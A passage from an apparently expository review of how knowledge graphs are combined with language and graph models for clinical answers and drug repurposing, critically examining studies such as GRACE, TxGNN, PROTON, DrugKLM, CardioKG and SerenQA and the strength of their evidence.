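### Relevant facts that do not add up to an answer

The main experiment in *GRACE* adds a trained network that scores how relevant each fact is to the question. A program gives the model these scores and the connections between facts, along with the whole graph. The network also estimates how well the graph as a whole supports an answer. If this estimate falls below a threshold, the program chooses "Insufficient information" without querying the model.

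The developers trained the network on pairs of intact and severed graphs. They trained it to give the intact graph a higher support score than either the severed graph or the intact graph paired with the wrong question. They then set the threshold using 300 other questions.

| What the model received | Intact | Link removed | Similar answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 62.8% | 55.4% | 62.1% |
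| Whole graph with relevance scores | 69.0% | 47.4% | 66.6% |
| The same, with the sufficiency check | 69.0% | 67.9% | 60.1% |

Relevance scores helped whenever the graph still supported an answer and did most harm when it didn't. In the warfarin graph, for example, the triples "CYP2C9 metabolises warfarin" and "warfarin can cause bleeding" are still relevant to the doctor's question after "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" is removed. Highlighting them makes the model more likely to answer, even though nothing in the graph now connects fluconazole to either one.

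Compared with giving the model the graph alone, the sufficiency check raised accuracy on severed paths from 55.41 to 67.85 per cent and average accuracy over all five states from 57.2 to 62.8 per cent. However, with the check, the system also declined some questions it could have answered from the graph, which left accuracy with similar answers added two points lower than with the graph alone.

The gain on severed paths may be partly an artefact. About 99 per cent of the severed graphs contain the phrase "Unknown entity", so the network could have learned to look for those words instead of judging whether the path was complete. A missing triple in a medical graph leaves no such marker. A developer should repeat the test with the phrase removed before relying on a check like this.

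The averages also can't show how many individual answers depended on the graph. The plain system answered 62.8 per cent of questions correctly with intact graphs and 55.4 per cent with severed ones, so it could have answered anywhere from 18 to 55 per cent correctly in both states. To measure dependence, the developers would have to compare the answers to each question in both states, as in the example with 180 answers.

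All the questions are about general facts in Wikidata, and the main comparison uses only one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to choose the answers. A medical graph could give different results, because models have learned some drug interactions well and others hardly at all.

### Early models that worked with ruined graphs

Researchers doubted displayed paths before today's language models existed. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, studied systems that combined a text model with a network that processed ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts. They trained each system on the original graph, then altered every link in it without further training. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one of the systems, MHGRN, on two sets of commonsense questions.

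| Graph used in the test | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| Relations swapped between links | 67.3 | 53.4 |
| Links moved to other nodes | 67.0 | 52.2 |
| All but ten links deleted | 67.6 | 51.0 |
| Relations chosen by a trained program | 67.7 | 55.5 |
| No graph in training or testing | 62.0 | 53.4 |

On OpenBookQA, the system scored almost as well when only ten links were left in the graph, and it still beat the version without a graph by more than five points. Even when Raman and colleagues replaced the system's entire representation of the graph with zeros, it scored 66.4 per cent. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than the facts in the graph, perhaps the larger network or the way it was trained.

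On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, simple damage to the graph lowered accuracy to roughly the level of the system without one, so the graph's content did matter there. The exception was a program trained to make the relations as implausible as possible while keeping accuracy high. Its success shows that a graph can look wrong to people and still help the model, though random errors would rarely have that effect.

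False relations also had little effect on two systems that recommend music and films. Swapping the relations changed their scores by no more than 0.01 points on either task.

Raman and colleagues then asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN had weighted most heavily on questions it had answered correctly. With the original graph, the average relevance rating was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters agreed with each other only slightly. They also saw a path for every answer option, including the wrong ones, which probably lowered the ratings. Still, a high weight evidently did not make a path a reliable explanation for a person.

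### Whether later models behave alike

Recent language models read triples as text, and large changes to those triples affect them much more. Canedo tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model from each of the three companies on 125 Wikidata questions. In one experiment, each question came with the facts for a different question. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how much the words of an answer overlap with the reference answer.

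| Instruction | Right facts | Another question's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Use the facts and your own knowledge | 0.627 | 0.231 |
| Use only the supplied facts | 0.579 | 0.005 |

So the OpenBookQA result did not recur in these models, although the tests differed. Raman's team mostly altered links among the relevant concepts, while Canedo removed everything relevant.

Nearly all of the remaining score of 0.231 came from knowledge stored in the models' parameters. The models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. The 0.006 is the better guide to how models would score on a hospital's private data when retrieval fetches the wrong facts.

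Under the strict instruction, the models depended almost completely on the supplied facts, but that does not prove faithfulness. They mostly declined to answer when the facts were about an unrelated subject. When the facts are right, a model could notice that they cover the question and then answer from memory. Supplying unrelated facts cannot detect this, but replacing the answer within the relevant facts, as *GRACE* does, would test for it.

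Canedo found that distractors had no measurable effect. The test kept 50 triples in the prompt, including the whole path to the answer, and replaced the rest with triples from an unrelated question. The score changed by 0.003. Unrelated documents sharply lowered accuracy in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' experiment, but Canedo's prompts were much shorter, and about half of each one was still relevant.

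Canedo also retracted an earlier finding that the graph lowered scores by 0.082 on questions with three links and 0.338 on those with four. The models with a graph had been told to use only the supplied facts, while the models without one could use anything they knew, a mistake that is easy to repeat. When both groups received the strict instruction, the graph raised scores by 0.268 on three-link questions and 0.147 on four-link questions, though the second gain comes from 12 questions and could be due to chance. With no facts in the prompt, the strict instruction alone reduced the score from 0.299 to 0.035.

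Answer format can also distort a comparison. With the right facts supplied, the strict instruction either lowered accuracy by 0.045 or raised it by 0.039, depending on how the scoring program parsed free-text answers. Both results were statistically significant. Comparisons of instructions should therefore require the same output format from every model.

### Why a model may fall back on what it already knows

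In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for signs of this fallback. They tested Llama 2 7B on 5,000 questions about films, gave it the triples needed to answer them, and calculated two scores for each answer.

One score concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each part of its input. It equals the share of attention on the shortest path between the question and the answer, minus the share on everything else. The other measures how similar the model's internal representation of the answer is to its representation of the supplied facts:

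*alignment = average over answer tokens t of maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ)*

Here *hₜ* is the model's internal state at token *t*, *gᵢ* represents supplied fact *i*, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Li and colleagues divided the answers into four groups by whether each score was high or low.

| Attention to the shortest path | Similarity to the supplied facts | Wrong answers, one-link questions | Wrong answers, two-link questions |
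|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |

In both tests, the model made the fewest mistakes when it spread its attention widely and its internal state stayed similar to the supplied facts. It made the most when that similarity was low. Li and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers, which store much of what a model learned in training, fail to incorporate the supplied facts, so the model relies on that stored knowledge instead. They consider attention a less stable signal than similarity, but on two-link questions it separated good answers from bad ones more clearly.

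The explanation is plausible but unproven. Low similarity shows that the model's internal state was far from the supplied facts, but doesn't show that it was close to something the model had memorised. Individually, the two signals also correlated only weakly with wrong answers on one-link questions (about 0.05 for attention and 0.15 for similarity). The researchers acknowledge that they observed the model's internal signals without changing them. A stronger test would alter the internal state and see whether the answer changed, just as the graph tests alter a triple.

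The two scores together helped a small program detect wrong answers. When comparing a wrong answer with a right one, it rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong about 83 per cent of the time for Llama 2 and 85 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. But the researchers calculated both scores from paths to the known correct answer, and a hospital doesn't have that answer when a doctor asks a new question. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

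### Comparing clinical summaries with and without evidence

A simpler test removes all the evidence at once. In *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, Gonehal, Wen and Novey give a clinical model the same prompts with and without evidence, and measure the proportion by which the evidence reduces unsupported claims. If the model makes 60 unsupported claims without the evidence and 15 with it, the index is (60 − 15) / 60, or 0.75.

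They tested four models on 119 lung cancer cases, with evidence from pathology, RNA measurements and clinical records. Given the evidence, the models supported between 81.9 and 93.2 per cent of their claims. The index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984, so models with similar support scores differed greatly in how much the evidence changed their output.

A low index can have two causes. The model may repeat the same unsupported content with or without the evidence, or it may decline to write much without the evidence, which leaves little to reduce. Gonehal and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing the meaning of the outputs written with and without the evidence. GPT-5.4 mini had a low index, but its outputs overlapped by only 3.2 per cent, which they interpret as appropriate refusal.

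They also say that the index reverses the usual safety ranking. When the models had the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash supported 93.2 per cent of its claims and Gemini 3 Flash supported 81.9 per cent. Without evidence, Gemini 3 Flash made unsupported claims in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with 64.8 per cent for the older model. Gemini 3 Flash doesn't seem safer to me, because it did worse in both conditions. The index is better used to measure how much a model depends on evidence, and a hospital still needs to know how many claims are wrong when the evidence is present.

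The test treats the evidence as a whole, so it cannot show which record supported which claim. It also did not use a knowledge graph. Developers could apply the same comparison to retrieved triples before testing individual paths, since there is little point in removing single links if removing the whole graph does not change the answer.

### When the path is the computation

None of these tests is needed to find out why a database query returned a result, because the triples that the query matched are the reason for it. The reference answers in *GRACE* come from queries of this kind, run on Wikidata. The warfarin query works the same way. The program has no parametric knowledge that could supply an answer, so the path it displays must be what produced the result.

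Removing a link then becomes an ordinary software test. The developer knows in advance what the program should return, and any other result is a bug. Alternative paths also cause less trouble, because the query can return every enzyme that fits. A program that displays only the first match gives an incomplete explanation, so it should list all the matches or state how many it found.

The guarantee doesn't cover every system that calculates with a graph. MHGRN processed a graph directly, but its answer came from learned weights, and its most heavily weighted path was only a partial record of the calculation. Restricted decoding ensures that the displayed path exists in the graph, but the model still writes the final answer. Each condition in a query or rule has a fixed effect on the result, and a person can work through the same steps by hand.

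Such a system may still use a language model in two places. If the model translates the doctor's question into a query, it may choose the wrong relation, and the program will then faithfully answer a different question. Showing the query in plain words lets the doctor notice this. If the model also puts the result into words, it may soften a warning or add a reason the program never used. A developer can test that step by changing the program's result from "held" to "no alert" and checking that the text changes to match. Alternatively, the developer can avoid the problem by using fixed wording.

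This approach covers only questions that can be written as a query or rule, but a doctor may also ask other kinds, such as how to explain the risk to a worried patient. A system can answer both kinds if its screen shows which statements a program computed and which the model wrote. The pharmacist would then know that the path through CYP2C9 caused the hold, and that the accompanying advice on monitoring came from the model and needs a separate check.

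## Using hybrid systems for drug repurposing and scientific hypotheses

A query can find the path from fluconazole to bleeding because the graph already contains every link in that path. A scientist looking for a new treatment needs a link that the graph lacks, so a program has to predict it, a task called link prediction.

Researchers use hybrid systems mostly for drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. Existing drugs have already been through safety tests, which saves time and money. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, report that about 30 per cent of drugs approved in the US later gain at least one further use, mostly because a doctor or patient happened to notice an unexpected benefit.

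Predictions of new treatments can't be checked against known answers. When Joy and Su asked BTE-RAG which gene matters most to a drug's effect, experts had already recorded the answer. But a missing link between a drug and a disease in a knowledge graph doesn't show whether the drug would work. Developers can test a system by hiding known treatments and checking whether it finds them, but only an experiment can confirm a new one.

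### How TxGNN predicts a link

Huang and colleagues trained a system called TxGNN on a version of PrimeKG with 9,388 indications and 30,675 contraindications. It ranks 7,957 drugs for each of 17,080 diseases, 92 per cent of which have no recorded treatment. TxGNN is a foundation model because one model, trained on the whole graph, covers all these diseases. It contains no language model. A prediction takes four steps:

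1. Every node starts with a random embedding.
2. For each type of relation, the program transforms the embeddings of a node's neighbours, averages them and adds the result to the node's own embedding. Repeating this brings in information from nodes further away.
3. For the disease in question, the program finds the diseases that share the most genes, symptoms, exposures and related diseases with it. It averages their embeddings and mixes the result into the disease's own.
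4. It scores each drug for that disease.

The third step helps with rare diseases, which have few links of their own. If three similar diseases share six, three and one neighbours with a rare disease, their embeddings get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The score in the last step is:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = Σ hₖ wₖ dₖ*

Here *h* is the disease's embedding, *d* is the drug's, and *w* is a list of weights for the relation. Suppose *h* is (0.8, −0.5), *d* is (0.9, 0.4) and the weights for "indication" are (2, 1). Then *s* is 1.24 and *p* is about 0.78. If the weights for "contraindication" are (−1, 2), the same pair scores about 0.25 for that relation. Real embeddings are much longer, and training adjusts the embeddings and weights until known pairs score higher than others. A score of 0.78 is useful for ranking drugs, but it doesn't mean the drug has a 78 per cent chance of working.

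Because the score comes from long lists of numbers, TxGNN has a separate module to explain it, which gives every link in the graph an importance between 0 and 1 and displays paths of important links from the drug to the disease. Huang and colleagues tested these importance values by deleting links and measuring the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Keeping only the 15 per cent of links with an importance above 0.5 barely changed AUPRC, from 0.890 to 0.886, while keeping only the other 85 per cent reduced it to 0.628.

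This is good evidence of faithfulness, but it is an average over many predictions. The displayed path may still be a minor reason for one drug's rank, and it may leave out the third step, in which the model uses information from similar diseases for a rare one.

### Hiding drugs, diseases and whole areas of medicine

The difficulty of a link prediction test depends on what the developers hide during training. If they hide random drug–disease pairs, the model can often copy the answer from a related disease. For example, a model trained on the fact that an antidepressant treats depression can easily predict that the same drug treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Huang and colleagues therefore also hid every drug for some diseases, and then for whole groups of related diseases. The table shows TxGNN's relative gain in AUPRC over the best of eight other methods.

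| What the developers hid | Gain for indications | Gain for contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| Random drug–disease pairs | 4.3% | About equal |
| All drugs for randomly chosen diseases | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| All drugs for a group of related diseases, and some other links | 0.5–59.3%, average 25.7% | 11.8–35.6%, average 18.7% |

The abstract gives gains of 49.2 and 35.1 per cent, well above the averages in the table. The results for individual disease groups are more informative because they range from almost no gain to a large one. BioBERT, an older language model, was TxGNN's strongest competitor for indications in seven of the nine groups. This suggests that text can help when a disease has few links in the graph, which is a reason to combine text with the graph.

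A model with a high AUPRC in a test can also make mostly wrong suggestions in practice. The 7,957 drugs and 17,080 diseases make about 136 million pairs, nearly all of them useless. If a model wrongly accepted one useless pair in a thousand, it would propose about 136,000 false treatments. Scientists therefore have to start with the highest-ranked pairs, but a test over all pairs gives little detail about that part of the ranking.

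Huang and colleagues also ran two checks with data from outside the graph. In one, they looked up ten drugs that US regulators had approved for new uses after the graph's cut-off date. TxGNN ranked two of the ten in the top 5 per cent for the relevant disease, a list of about 400 drugs. A random ranking would put only 0.5 drugs there on average, so the result is encouraging, but with so few drugs it could easily be chance.

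The other check used the records of 1.27 million patients at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. The researchers calculated, on a logarithmic scale, how much more often doctors gave a drug to patients with a certain disease than to other patients. TxGNN's top new suggestions averaged 2.26, compared with 2.92 for approved treatments and 1.09 for drug–disease pairs in general. So the model's suggestions resemble what doctors prescribe, but that doesn't establish that the drugs work. Some patients will also have taken them for another condition that often accompanies the disease, a form of confounding that Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

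### Twelve experts and sixteen predictions

Huang and colleagues tested whether the displayed paths help people by asking five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists to judge 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. The participants saw some predictions with an explanation and some without.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54.2% | 79.2% |
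| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Average time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds |

The published 46 per cent gain in accuracy is relative and corresponds to 25 percentage points. Eleven of the 12 participants found the explanations valuable. The extra time suggests that people read and thought about the paths.

But a participant who simply agreed with all 16 predictions would have been right 75 per cent of the time. With explanations, the experts scored only four points higher, so seeing the paths may mainly have made them more likely to agree. If the mix of right and wrong predictions was the same in both conditions, they could have scored 79.2 per cent while rejecting anywhere from 17 to 100 per cent of the wrong predictions. How often they caught the four errors matters most, and a better test would include as many wrong predictions as right ones. Huang and colleagues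 describe the study as a pilot and recommend a larger one.

### Successors to TxGNN

PROTON, from the same laboratory, covers only diseases of the nervous system. Noori, Polonuer and colleagues trained it on a graph of 147,020 nodes and about 7.4 million links, which includes data on individual cell types in the human brain (*Graph AI generates neurological hypotheses validated in molecular, organoid, and clinical systems*, 2025). The model has 578 million parameters and, like TxGNN, learns by predicting links. The team used a literature search program to check the graph's links around six diseases and found published support for 84 per cent of them.

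They then compared PROTON's predictions with several kinds of data. For Parkinson's disease, they used it to rank proteins by their connection to the disease and to alpha-synuclein, a protein that builds up in patients' neurons. They left out every gene or protein directly linked to either one in the graph, so the model couldn't score well just by repeating those links. For five of six earlier laboratory screens, the top of the ranking contained significantly more of the screen's hits than expected.

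In another test, the researchers trained PROTON further on pesticides that a population study had linked to Parkinson's disease, then used it to rank 696 pesticides. They checked where it placed four that had been toxic to a patient's neurons in earlier experiments. These ranked 9th, 118th, 119th and somewhere below the top quarter. This is a modest success, with one very good result and two fair ones, and the experimental results were already known.

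The strongest evidence concerns bipolar disorder. PROTON identified calcitriol, a form of vitamin D, as a possible treatment, and the researchers tested it on cortical organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from patients' cells. Calcitriol reversed some of the changes in protein levels that they had observed in this tissue. The experiment tested a new prediction, but it doesn't establish that calcitriol improves patients' mood.

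Wei, Day and colleagues (2026) added a language model in *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization*. Their system, DrugKLM, gets candidate drugs both from models trained on PrimeKG and from a language model that first lists a disease's mechanisms and then names drugs that act on them. For each candidate, a program collects graph paths, text from papers and drug labels, and data on how the drug changes gene activity. The language model uses this evidence to score the candidate from 0 to 100.

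The table shows how many of 1,145 known treatments for 91 diseases each source of candidates found.

| Source of candidates | Known treatments found |
|---|---|
| Language model, single prompt | 14.2% |
| Language model, asked for mechanisms first | 60.3% |
| Two graph models | 67.9% |
| Graph models and language model together | 81.1% |

The graph and the language model found partly different drugs, which supports combining them. But this measure doesn't penalize wrong suggestions, so adding a second list can never lower it. These treatments are also well known, so they were probably in the language model's training data, and many of them may be in PrimeKG.

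Wei and colleagues also compared DrugKLM's scores with patients' survival in 12 cancers. The correlation was statistically significant but very weak (−0.149), accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. The negative value means that higher scores went with better survival. The researchers looked at whether gene activity in each tumour resembled the activity that the drug causes in cell cultures; the patients had not necessarily taken the drugs.

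Leaving out any one of the drug, gene or pathway evidence weakened the correlation. Stopping the language model from reasoning step by step weakened it more. Because graph paths appear in both the drug and the gene evidence, these tests don't isolate the graph's contribution.

Other groups are working on similar combinations. *DrugReason* (2026) describes a system that sends different paths to specialised sub-models and adds mechanisms proposed by a language model. *Network Medicine GPT* (Baumbach, 2026) describes a model that learns from a biomedical graph by filling in masked nodes, much as GraphMERT learns to fill in masked words.

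### Adding heart scans to the graph

Most medical graphs contain only general facts, but CardioKG also includes measurements from individual people. In *A multimodal vision knowledge graph of cardiovascular disease*, Rjoob, McGurk and colleagues (2025) used magnetic resonance scans of 9,584 people from UK Biobank, a large health study. A neural network measured 21 features of each heart and aorta, such as chamber volume. The researchers combined these measurements with 18 databases into a graph of 33,277 nodes and about 1.2 million links. CardioKG contains no language model either. One model turns the nodes into embeddings, and a simple classifier uses them to predict which genes and drugs are relevant to a disease.

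For each disease, Rjoob and colleagues took the ten genes with the highest predictions. They counted how many of these genes can be targeted by existing drugs and how many biological pathways relevant to the disease involve them. They then repeated the analysis without the scans.

| | Relevant pathways, with and without scans | Genes that drugs can target, with and without scans |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 66 and 4 | 5 and 2 |
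| Atrial fibrillation | 14 and 1 | 7 and 2 |
| Heart attack | 42 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

Removing the scans also made the classifier less accurate, so the measurements evidently help. But the pathway counts exaggerate the benefit. The ten genes for heart failure matched 815 pathways, and the researchers counted 66 of them as relevant. A gene involved in many pathways also doesn't necessarily cause the disease.

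Their best-supported drug prediction is methotrexate for heart failure. Doctors already prescribe it for rheumatoid arthritis, so the researchers could compare patients who had both diseases. Among 181 such patients in UK Biobank, those on methotrexate had a 35 per cent lower risk of death than those on two other arthritis drugs (hazard ratio 0.65, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.89). In a second group of patients, the risk of death or severe symptoms was 29 per cent lower, though the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.99.

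Neither comparison is a trial, so the difference may partly reflect which patients could take methotrexate. Doctors often avoid it in patients with poor kidney function, who are also more likely to die of heart failure. The researchers matched similar patients in the second collection, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Methotrexate was also a top prediction for atrial fibrillation, but patients with that condition who took it did not live significantly longer. Too few people took the other predicted drugs for a comparison.

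As further support, Rjoob and colleagues point out that the embeddings of the predicted drugs resemble those of approved ones. But the classifier had learned to recognize approved drugs from those same embeddings, so the drugs it picked were bound to resemble them.

### Prompting language models with unfamiliar paths

A program can also use a path to generate a hypothesis without predicting any particular link. Ghafarollahi and Buehler (2025) do this in SciAgents, a system for materials inspired by living things. According to the summary in *AI-Supervisor* (2026), SciAgents builds a graph of concepts from scientific papers and samples random paths through it. Four language-model agents, an "Ontologist", two "Scientists" and a "Critic", then turn a path into a research proposal of about 8,100 words.

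In a made-up example, a path might run from silk through folded proteins and toughness to nacre, the lining of some seashells. The agents could then propose a material in which silk proteins are layered the way minerals are layered in nacre. A random path can link concepts that researchers seldom combine, while the shortest path would tend to follow a familiar connection.

*AI-Supervisor* contrasts this with relying on the language model alone, stating that "gaps emerge from graph structure rather than LLM hallucination". This is true only of the starting concepts. A gap in the graph may mark an idea nobody has tried, an idea that makes no sense, or a paper the extraction missed. The agents also write the proposed mechanism and expected results themselves, and these can be wrong even if every link on the path is right.

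SciAgents writes proposals but has no stage that carries out or evaluates the proposed work, and its Critic is another language model, so the proposals are untested hypotheses. Researchers could test whether the graph improves them by giving the agents real paths, shuffled paths or no paths, and having materials scientists rate the results without knowing which the agents received.

The SerenQA benchmark comes closer to testing discovery in medicine. In *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,529 questions from the Clinical Knowledge Graph, with about four answers each on average. They ranked the answers by surprise and usefulness, then removed links from the graph to hide the top fifth (at least one per question). A language model starts from the remaining answers and follows up to three links through the graph, choosing which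 nodes to visit at each step.

The researchers made the ranking in three ways: by averaging scores from four language models, by having six people with medical training revise those scores, and by using a formula to add up relevance, novelty and surprise. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, found 5.0 per cent of the hidden answers in the first ranking, 9.5 per cent in the second and 13.4 per cent in the third. Most models did better without a written summary of the facts found so far, perhaps because the summaries introduced errors. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

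The formula's choices agreed closely with the human annotators', but Wang and colleagues had tuned its weights to match theirs. More importantly, the hidden answers are known facts. A model could find one because it memorized information about the drug in training, and a good idea that nobody has recorded earns no points. SerenQA therefore measures how well a model rediscovers unusual facts, and a high score would be only indirect evidence that it can find new ones.

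### Rules that should bind and facts that should only inform

When a new treatment is first proposed, the knowledge graph doesn't contain the triple for it. A closed-world check would reject that triple as unsupported, and restricted decoding would prevent the model from writing it. These methods suit a hospital that wants answers from accepted knowledge, but in research they would remove the proposals scientists are looking for.

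Dropping all constraints would waste effort on impossible ideas. A program can safely reject a drug molecule in which a carbon atom has five ordinary bonds, or a reaction that creates atoms from nothing, because these rules don't depend on what researchers have studied. But most of a medical graph records what people have found so far, such as "this drug treats this disease" or "this gene affects this symptom". These findings should raise or lower a proposal's rank without deciding whether it is kept. The same applies to the drug–enzyme triples behind MedRule-KG's chemistry tasks, since later experiments may correct them.

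| Statement | Example | Use in a search for hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or physical law | A reaction can't create atoms | Reject violations |
| Type rule in the ontology | A disease can't inhibit an enzyme | Reject violations, but check the ontology |
| Safety rule for certain patients | No thalidomide in pregnancy | Block the use in those patients, keep the drug for others |
| Failed trial | The drug didn't help at one dose | Lower the rank and show the reason |
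| Recorded association | The drug acts on a gene linked to the disease | Raise the rank |
| No recorded link | Nobody has entered a treatment | Don't treat as evidence against the drug |

Thalidomide shows why the scope of a safety rule matters. Doctors gave it for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects. As Huang and colleagues note, it was repurposed for a complication of leprosy in 1964 and for multiple myeloma in 2006. A rule that excluded thalidomide for everyone would have ruled out both of these uses.

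A graph can also restrict a search by lacking a term. PrimeKG has no node for cutaneous melanoma, the most common form of melanoma, so DrugKLM's graph models search for "melanoma" instead. The language model still receives the original description and can suggest drugs for the cutaneous form, so the hybrid is less restrictive than the graph alone in this case.

Abo-Dahab, Hernandez and Arechiga Duran (2026) found in *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* that leaving the chemical structure of drugs out of their model slightly improved its predictions of which proteins the drugs act on, raising AUPRC from 0.563 to 0.579. A program could still use chemical structure to reject impossible molecules, even if it does little to help rank the possible ones.

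### How a prediction can look better than it is

Test data can easily leak into training data. If a graph stores each link in both directions, hiding "drug treats disease" achieves nothing when "disease treated by drug" stays in the graph. The treatment may also remain under another name for the same disease. Language models add another source of leakage because they may have been trained on a paper that describes the hidden treatment.

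Splitting the data by date is a good remedy because scientists also have to make predictions without knowing the future. Abo-Dahab and colleagues trained their models on links up to 2022 and tested them on links from 2023 to 2025. They also made the test harder by choosing as wrong answers drugs that had been tried for a disease but not approved for it, instead of random drug-disease pairs, which are easy to reject.

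Both ideas are sound, but the details weaken them. The researchers dated treatments using approval dates that seem to be mostly for the drug itself, not for each of its uses. An old drug that gained a new use in 2024 could therefore end up in the training data, although a repurposing test is meant to evaluate such drugs. Their rule for wrong answers also appears to count drugs still in late-stage trials as failures.

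They then checked the top 14 predictions that were new to their graph and found that six were established treatments. This shows that the model can fill gaps in a graph, but those six predictions are not discoveries.

Well-studied drugs can also rank highly just because they have many links in the graph. Wei and colleagues had clinicians and cancer researchers review the top 30 drugs from TxGNN and DrugKLM for five cancers. TxGNN more often gave high ranks to older chemotherapy drugs such as lomustine and carmustine, which have many links because doctors use them for many cancers. DrugKLM tended to rank drugs that target a particular mutation higher.

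DrugKLM may have a similar bias, since one of its graph models gives more weight to links with more publications, and its language model looks for published evidence. Every system should therefore have to beat a simple ranking of drugs by their number of links, to show that its graph provides more than a measure of which drugs are popular.

A convincing path between a drug and a disease is also weak evidence, because one can nearly always be found. PrimeKG is a single connected graph, so each drug in it has a path to each disease, whether or not the drug helps. For example, TxGNN's top suggestion for Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, is the acne drug tretinoin. Part of the displayed explanation runs through albumin, a protein that carries tretinoin in the blood. Albumin also carries many other drugs, including warfarin, so this link is little reason to choose tretinoin.

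TxGNN's top suggestion for Wilson's disease is deferasirox. Huang and colleagues support it with a strong association in the hospital records and published evidence that the drug may remove iron from the liver. But Wilson's disease causes copper, not iron, to accumulate, so the evidence about iron doesn't support the suggestion, though the drug may still help. Developers could measure the risk that a plausible explanation will mislead experts by having the system explain both right and wrong predictions and asking experts to tell them apart.

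### Which predictions have experimental support

The word "validated" covers very different evidence in these papers. The table sorts the main predictions by what researchers did to check them.

| Prediction | System | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcitriol for bipolar disorder | PROTON | New experiment on tissue grown from patients' cells | An effect on proteins in the laboratory |
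| Pesticides toxic to neurons | PROTON | Earlier laboratory results, hidden from the model | Recovery of known results |
| Five drugs against dementia | PROTON | Records of 610,524 patients | An association with lower risk |
| Methotrexate for heart failure | CardioKG | Two groups of patients who also had arthritis | An association with better outcomes |
| Atovaquone for melanoma | DrugKLM | Gene activity in tumours | Plausibility |
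| Zolpidem for Kleefstra syndrome | TxGNN | Anecdotes and some studies in other brain conditions | Plausibility |
| New materials | SciAgents | Written proposals | Nothing beyond the argument itself |

Atovaquone, a drug for parasitic infections, has the most elaborate support of the predictions that nobody tested in a laboratory. It blocks part of the cell's energy supply, so Wei and colleagues looked at three genes for that part and found that patients whose tumours had low activity in them survived longer. But low gene activity is only a stand-in for treatment with the drug, and the patients may have differed in other ways. The system had also selected atovaquone partly because earlier laboratory studies of melanoma were positive, so the idea was not entirely new.

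None of these predictions has yet led to a randomised trial that shows a benefit for patients. Only one, PROTON's prediction about calcitriol, was tested in a new laboratory experiment. The graph was central to that prediction because PROTON learned only from the graph.

Discoveries by agents that search papers and write hypotheses are harder to credit to a knowledge graph. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) cites two prominent systems of this kind, Robin and Co-Scientist, alongside SciAgents, but that doesn't mean a knowledge graph contributed to their results. To show that a graph helped, developers would have to run the same system with and without it, under the same limits on calls and experiments, and compare how many proposals succeed in the laboratory.

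## Use by clinicians, deployment and regulation

Scientists can test a proposed drug in the laboratory before they rely on it, but a doctor who gets advice about a prescription usually has to accept or reject it immediately. The practical value of a displayed path therefore depends on whether it helps the doctor tell good advice from bad.

### Ten doctors and a rare hormone disorder

In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for clinical decision support*, Saidu and Wall (2026) gave ten doctors a language model backed by a small knowledge graph. Nine had one to three years of experience. The graph covers epilepsy and pseudohypoparathyroidism (PHP), a group of rare disorders in which the body resists parathyroid hormone and which doctors sometimes mistake for epilepsy. Saidu and Wall built it by hand from textbooks, guidelines and papers. For each question, a program retrieves triples from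 the graph, adds them to the input of GPT-4o mini and instructs the model to answer only from them. The program doesn't rank the triples and can retrieve up to 1,000. The graph has only 252 links, so the model may sometimes receive all of it.

Each doctor worked through three simulated cases, with an interviewer playing the patient. Two patients had forms of PHP, and the third had severe malaria, which the graph doesn't cover. The doctors then repeated the same cases with the model's help.

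| | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case (PHP type 1A) | 1 of 10 identified PHP | 9 of 10 identified PHP, one with the right subtype |
| Unusual case (pseudo-PHP) | None identified it | 5 of 10 identified it, and 3 more said PHP without a subtype |
| Average time, typical case | 285 seconds | 247 seconds |
| Average time, unusual case | 561 seconds | 328 seconds |

The diagnoses in the table come from each doctor's results. The paper's discussion gives lower figures, with seven doctors identifying PHP in the typical case and four identifying pseudo-PHP in the unusual one. The paper's summary of how closely the doctors followed the model also seems to swap the two cases.

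Even the lower figures are a large improvement, but the model may not explain all of it. The doctors had already questioned the patient and thought about the case once. Using a tool that covers only two diseases also gives them a strong hint. Saidu and Wall acknowledge that they cannot conclude what caused the time savings because the cases were repeated, although their abstract says that AI assistance "significantly reduced time-to-diagnosis". In the typical case, four of the nine doctors with complete timings were slower with the model.

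The doctors' confidence is more worrying. According to the individual ratings, nine of the ten felt more confident about the unusual case after using the model. They included four of the five who had not reached the right diagnosis. (The text reports an increase for only six doctors.)

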